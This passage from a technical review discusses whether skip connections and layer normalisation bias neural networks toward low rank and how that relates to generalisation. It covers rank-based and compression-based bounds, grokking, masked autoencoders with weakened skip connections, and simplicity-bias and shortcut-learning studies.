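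Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, looked for the same alignment in more than 30 pretrained language models, again leaving out the identity. They found it in the trained models but not in untrained ones, and it grew steadily across the public training checkpoints of two Pythia models. Two full-rank matrices can share all their singular vectors, so alignment does not imply low rank. But it can lower the rank of the whole network, because when layers amplify the same directions most, the differences in amplification compound across layers. Aubry and colleagues did not remove the skip connections, and neither they nor Li and Papyan varied the normalisation.

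## When a bias toward low rank improves generalisation

A low-rank weight matrix leaves training less freedom to fit noise. A 500 × 500 matrix has 250,000 free parameters, but only 9,900 if its rank is 10. Statistical learning theory uses such counts to bound the generalisation gap, which is a model's error on new data minus its error on the training data. As a rule of thumb, the gap is at most about the square root of the ratio of free parameters to training examples. If skip connections or layer normalisation did lower rank, they could improve generalisation in this way.

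### A bound based on rank

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, proved a bound that replaces the full parameter count with a count based on rank. For a fully connected network with L layers of width w, and leaving out constants, logarithms, smaller terms and a factor that equals 1 at p = 0, it is

gap ≲ √( (L/N) · Σ S^(2p/(p+2)) · r_p^(2/(p+2)) · (2w)^(1+p/(p+2)) )

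The sum runs over the layers, and N is the number of training examples. S is the length of the longest input multiplied by the largest singular value of every layer, so it limits how far the network can stretch an input. The soft rank r_p is Σσᵢ^p / σ₁^p, which is the ordinary rank at p = 0 and the stable rank at p = 2. For a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, it is 4 at p = 0, 2 at p = 1 and 1.38 at p = 2.

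One can choose p between 0 and 2 after training, separately for each layer. A larger p makes small singular values count for less but makes the bound more sensitive to S. At p = 0, the bound no longer depends on S and becomes √(2wrL²/N), where r is the rank of each weight matrix. Doubling the width at fixed rank then doubles the quantity under the root, whereas using an ordinary parameter count would quadruple it.

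The proof splits the singular values of each matrix at a threshold. It counts the large ones as parameters and bounds the effect of the others using their small size. With a threshold of 1.5, the example matrix splits into a part of rank 2 and a remainder whose squared entries sum to 2.

The bound is far too loose to account for real accuracy. For four 500 × 500 matrices of rank 10 and 60,000 training examples, 2wrL² is 160,000, so the bound on the gap is about 1.6, while an error rate can never exceed 1. An ordinary parameter count gives about 8.2. Reducing the rank-based bound to 0.1 would take 16 million examples, even ignoring the constants and logarithms. Ledent and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is vacuous for large networks, meaning that it rules out no error rate.

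They also compared their bound with earlier bounds on trained networks, using only the leading term of each. On MNIST, they placed four linear layers before each non-linear hidden layer and used strong weight decay, both of which lower the rank. As they widened the hidden layers from 300 to 700 units, the actual generalisation gap stayed about the same, and their bound grew more slowly than the others. The rank therefore reflects something about these networks that the parameter count does not capture, although the comparison does not predict their accuracy.

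Ledent and colleagues' bound does not cover residual networks or transformers, which they leave to future work. It also requires low-rank weights, whereas trained transformers mostly have low-rank features. One can subtract a fixed reference matrix, such as the starting weights, before measuring the rank. That would suit transformers, whose weight changes have lower rank than the weights themselves, but Ledent and colleagues generally get better bounds without subtracting anything.

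Compression has given much tighter guarantees. If a code chosen before training can describe the trained model in C bits, the gap is at most about √(0.35 C/N) for a loss between 0 and 1. A model that compresses to a million bits and trains on 100 million independent examples has a gap of at most 0.06. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds for language models, of up to about 800 million parameters, and the bounds improved as the models grew. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those bounds held only for compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text. The later paper extends informative bounds to models with 70 billion parameters. Low rank is one way to make a model compressible, but these bounds depend on total description length, so they do not show that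 low rank is why the models generalise.

### Targets with few dimensions

A bound on the generalisation gap does not bound the test error, because a network whose rank is too low for its task does equally badly on training and test data. Low rank can therefore only help if the target itself has low-rank structure. Even then, weight decay can reduce the rank too far. Jacot showed that at sufficient depth the minimum-norm network is nearly rank one even when the true function has rank 4.

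The clearest successes come from tasks with a known hidden structure, such as the rank-4 translation task, where stochastic gradient descent (SGD) generalised to unseen pairs of formats and simplified Muon did not. Dragutinović and colleagues ran a similar test on a small two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. Each training sequence moves around a cycle of eight numbers in constant steps. For example, a step of 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. They trained the network on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on a step of −2.

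The SGD-trained transformer predicted the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the step of 2, but the Muon-trained one did poorly on −2. SGD's solution was effectively low-rank and used one head more than the other, while Muon's used both heads about equally. Dragutinović and colleagues suggest that SGD, by learning one component at a time, finds a rule that several steps share, and that Muon learns the steps more separately. Changing the order of the training data did not fix Muon's poor result, but forcing the weights to learn in sequence helped. These tasks were designed to reward a shared rule, and SGD is too unstable to be a practical alternative for training large models.

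Modular addition also has a low-dimensional solution. Networks learn it by representing the inputs a and b as sines and cosines of different frequencies. Each frequency needs only two dimensions, so a solution with five frequencies needs ten, even if there are more than a hundred possible answers. Small transformers often memorise the training examples long before they find this solution, a delay called grokking.

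Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, tested whether the position of layer normalisation changes the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. They trained one-layer transformers with skip connections to add two numbers modulo 113 (so 100 + 50 gives 37), and varied which parts of the block received normalised inputs.

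| Inputs that LayerNorm rescales | Speed of generalisation |
|---|---|
| Feedforward branch only | Fastest |
| Feedforward branch and attention | Second |
| Attention only | Slightly faster than without LayerNorm |
| None | Slow |
| Queries and keys only | No generalisation within 10,000 epochs |

The second row is the usual Pre-Norm arrangement. Results with RMSNorm were very similar, and the findings also held for three-layer transformers.

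Singh and colleagues propose that, without LayerNorm, the feedforward branch can memorise examples by using the length of its input vector as a shortcut. To test this, they trained a transformer without LayerNorm and regularly measured its training loss with the feedforward inputs rescaled to length 1. During memorisation this loss was far above the ordinary training loss, so the network depended heavily on length. The rescaled loss then fell as the test loss fell. Applying LayerNorm to the feedforward input, which removes the shortcut from the start, sped up generalisation. Normalising only the value inputs, which removes part of the variation in length, sped it up less.

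Normalising the queries and keys had the opposite effect. To add a and b, the final token must spread its attention over both positions. Singh and colleagues found that LayerNorm on the query and key inputs made attention more concentrated. They attribute this to training no longer being able to adjust the embeddings' length. The query and key matrices can still change the scale of the attention scores, so this explanation is incomplete.

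The effective rank of the final features fell earliest in the transformers that generalised earliest, and stronger weight decay both lowered the rank and shortened the delay before generalisation. Normalising only the attention inputs sped up generalisation slightly but did not bring the rank below the lowest value reached without LayerNorm. All the main variants ended at the same kind of wave-based solution. So LayerNorm affected when the transformers found the solution that generalises, but the experiment gives little evidence that it changed which solution they eventually learned.

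Singh and colleagues also question whether grokking is a switch out of the lazy regime, because in their runs the features changed throughout training. They limit their conclusions to small transformers, modular addition and adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

### Weaker skip connections in masked autoencoders

Natural data rarely have a known rank, so researchers have to judge low-rank features by how useful they are. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* did this with masked autoencoders, in which an encoder processes the visible patches of an image and a decoder fills in the hidden ones. In each encoder block the skip connection carries only a share α of its input:

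h_new = αh + f(h)

The share falls in equal steps from nearly 1 in the first block to a minimum in the last. With 12 blocks and a minimum of 0.6, the input's direct contribution to the final features falls to about 0.2%, because the attention and feedforward layers in each block both shrink it.

Weakening the skip connections improved ImageNet accuracy in two of three tests. Accuracy rose from 27.4% to 63.9% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by its 20 closest matches, and from 67.8% to 72.7% for a linear classifier trained on the frozen features (linear probing). It fell slightly, from 83.6% to 82.9%, when all the weights were retrained on the labels. The researchers argue that retraining changes the features too much to measure their original quality. That is reasonable, but the weaker skip connections brought no gain for a user who intends to retrain the model.

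The table shows linear probing accuracy, in per cent, on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes.

| Share carried by the last skip connection | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks, 768 dimensions | 83.6 | 81.8 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 76.5 |
| 24 blocks, 1,024 dimensions | 84.3 | 86.0 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 81.4 |

The gains are large enough that the 12-block model with the weakest skip connections beats the 24-block model with ordinary ones. Training became unstable at shares of 0.4 or less. Multiplying only the branch f(h) by 0.71 hardly helped (76.9%), whereas multiplying the whole sum h + f(h) by 0.71 gave 82.6%. This fits Everett's analysis of Pre-Norm networks. Shrinking the sum stops h from growing, so later branches keep their influence.

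Unlike the standard masked autoencoder, the modified encoder also sends features from every other block straight to the decoder. Without these connections, accuracy at a share of 0.6 dropped from 83.6% to 61.5%, compared with 76.5% for full-strength skip connections. Weaker skip connections therefore helped only when pixel detail had another route to the decoder. The ImageNet comparison with the standard model weakens the skip connections and adds the connections to the decoder at once. In image-generating diffusion models, the researchers separated the effects of the two changes, and weakening the skip connections improved image quality beyond what the extra connections achieved.

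To see whether rank was involved, they tracked the effective rank of the 12-block model's features through training. In early epochs, models with weaker skip connections had both lower effective rank and higher probing accuracy. This pattern later became less regular, perhaps because the branches grew to offset the weaker skip connections, but models with a final share of 0.5 or 0.6 still had lower rank and better accuracy than those with 0.7 to 1. This is only a correlation across a handful of settings. Weaker skip connections also stop low-level image detail from reaching the last block, which could improve the features regardless of their rank.

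Two other results from the same work count against a general link between lower rank and better generalisation. In image classifiers with 8 to 16 residual blocks, the effective rank fell as depth increased while test accuracy stayed about the same. Weakening the skip connections of a standard ResNet-18 lowered the rank but raised accuracy only from 93.6% to 94.4%. The researchers also found that their method does not extend easily to contrastive learning, which trains a model to give different images different features and so raises the rank. Contrastive models nevertheless had some of the best features in their comparison. One such model, DINO, reached 78.2% with linear probing, compared with 72.7% for the modified autoencoder. Whether lower rank is better thus depends on the kind of features the training objective requires.

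### Two kinds of margin

Compression can also make a classifier fragile by moving examples closer to its decision boundary. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis found that MNIST networks with lower rank had lower test accuracy, which they attributed to smaller margins. In the earlier paper *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. In one, a linear boundary on the first of 50 coordinates separates the classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four linear pieces.

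Shah and colleagues trained networks on inputs with 50 coordinates and found that the networks used only the first. Shuffling the other 49 between examples changed nothing, while shuffling the first reduced the predictions to chance. A classifier that used all 50 would keep examples roughly seven times further from its boundary than one that used a single coordinate. Adding the same small change to every input was enough to flip the networks' answers, and 99.6% of that change fell on the first coordinate. Training on deliberately perturbed examples improved robustness only partly, and the networks still ignored the other, more complex coordinates.

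*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defines simplicity bias in terms of rank. A model has this bias if its output depends only on a low-rank projection of the input, even though another model could classify accurately from what the projection leaves out. The paper proves that this happens in very wide networks with one hidden layer when only one coordinate separates the classes linearly, and does so with a large enough margin, however many useful non-linear features there are. If gradient flow converges under these conditions, every neuron responds only to that coordinate and the projection has rank one.

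The solution they describe is also a maximum-margin classifier, where the margin is the smallest score for the correct class at a fixed weight size. Shah and colleagues instead measure how far an input has to move to cross the boundary. Training can therefore maximise the first margin and leave the second small, as also happens in deep linear classifiers that settle into low-rank arrangements. Compression is safe only if it preserves the distance to the boundary, which maximising the first margin does not guarantee.

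### Shortcuts and shifted data

Relying on one simple feature does the most damage when that feature stops predicting the label. Shah and colleagues joined images of handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, so that every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four architectures, including ResNet-50, learned to use only the digit, even though the photograph alone would have been enough for about 95% accuracy. When the digits were shuffled, accuracy fell to chance. GoogLeNet behaved in the same way without skip connections, so they are not necessary for this failure.

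A bias toward simple features can reduce test accuracy when the simplest feature is less predictive than the others, even if the training and test data come from the same distribution. In another dataset, the simple coordinate could predict only 95% of labels, while each complex one could predict all of them. Networks trained without the simple coordinate reached 100% test accuracy, but those trained with it ignored the complex coordinates and reached about 95%, even after a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay.

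A low-rank bias is also not always harmful when test data differ from training data. SGD succeeded on the unseen format pairs and the unseen step of −2 because the same low-rank rule still held. The effect of the bias depends on whether the feature that training finds first remains valid on the test data.

Dragutinović and colleagues varied the strength of a shortcut. They added one pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit, and then tested the networks on digits without it. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon because it learned the shape of the digit first. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first, and Muon, which learns both at once, did better. So a simplicity bias helps when the real structure is a stronger feature than the shortcut, and otherwise hurts. The comparison uses the best accuracy reached at any point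 in training, which a developer could find only by testing on images without the pixel.

Which feature a network learns may also depend on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a model and the labels it fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut gets 95% of labels right and a complex feature gets all of them. Recording the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example, so if the complex feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice after about 3,500 examples. In a partly synthetic benchmark, trained networks changed features along the same path as ideal compressors. By this account, more data never removes the advantage of a shortcut that is right on every training example.

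Morwani and colleagues found that networks trained on real photographs also depended on a low-dimensional projection, including on a bird dataset in which the background often predicts the label. They then trained a second network on the same data after removing the directions the first had used. Combining the two made predictions on noisy images much more reliable. Ordinary ensembles had failed to help on Shah and colleagues' data because every member learned the same simple feature.

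Training for longer could make the problem worse. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that, when small two-layer networks train to zero loss, a few neurons can come to determine the whole output. The paper hypothesises that larger networks trained to a very small loss may be harder to adapt to new tasks.

### Linking architecture, rank and test error

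To show that an architecture improves generalisation through rank, an experiment would have to change the architecture, measure the rank, and then change the rank by other means. Suppose that removing the skip connections from a small transformer lowered the effective rank of its features from 40 to 10 and its test error from 8% to 6%. The experiment would then keep the skip connections and cap the rank at 10, for example by passing the features through a narrow layer. If the error also fell to 6%, rank could account for the improvement. If it stayed at 8%, some other effect of removing the skip connections would have to explain the improvement.

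An experiment to test this needs targets of known rank, both low and high, because a real low-rank bias should improve generalisation on low-rank targets and worsen it on high-rank ones. It should also compare networks with and without normalisation, adjusting the learning rate for each, since removing normalisation changes how fast the weights change direction. All the networks must reach the same training loss, or a failure to train could look like a preference for low rank. This limits the depth, since in Li and Papyan's experiments a plain network trained successfully with eight blocks but not with sixteen.

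None of these studies establishes that an architectural change improves generalisation by lowering rank. The masked-autoencoder study comes closest, because it changed the skip connections and measured both rank and accuracy, but it did not control rank separately. Singh and colleagues did the same for the position of LayerNorm, and their target has a known structure, so adding a cap on the rank would be a small extension. Huh and colleagues penalised rank directly in image classifiers, which improved accuracy far less than adding linear layers did, but they did not combine the penalty with changes to skip connections or normalisation. Dragutinović and colleagues used a target of known rank but changed the optimiser instead of the architecture.
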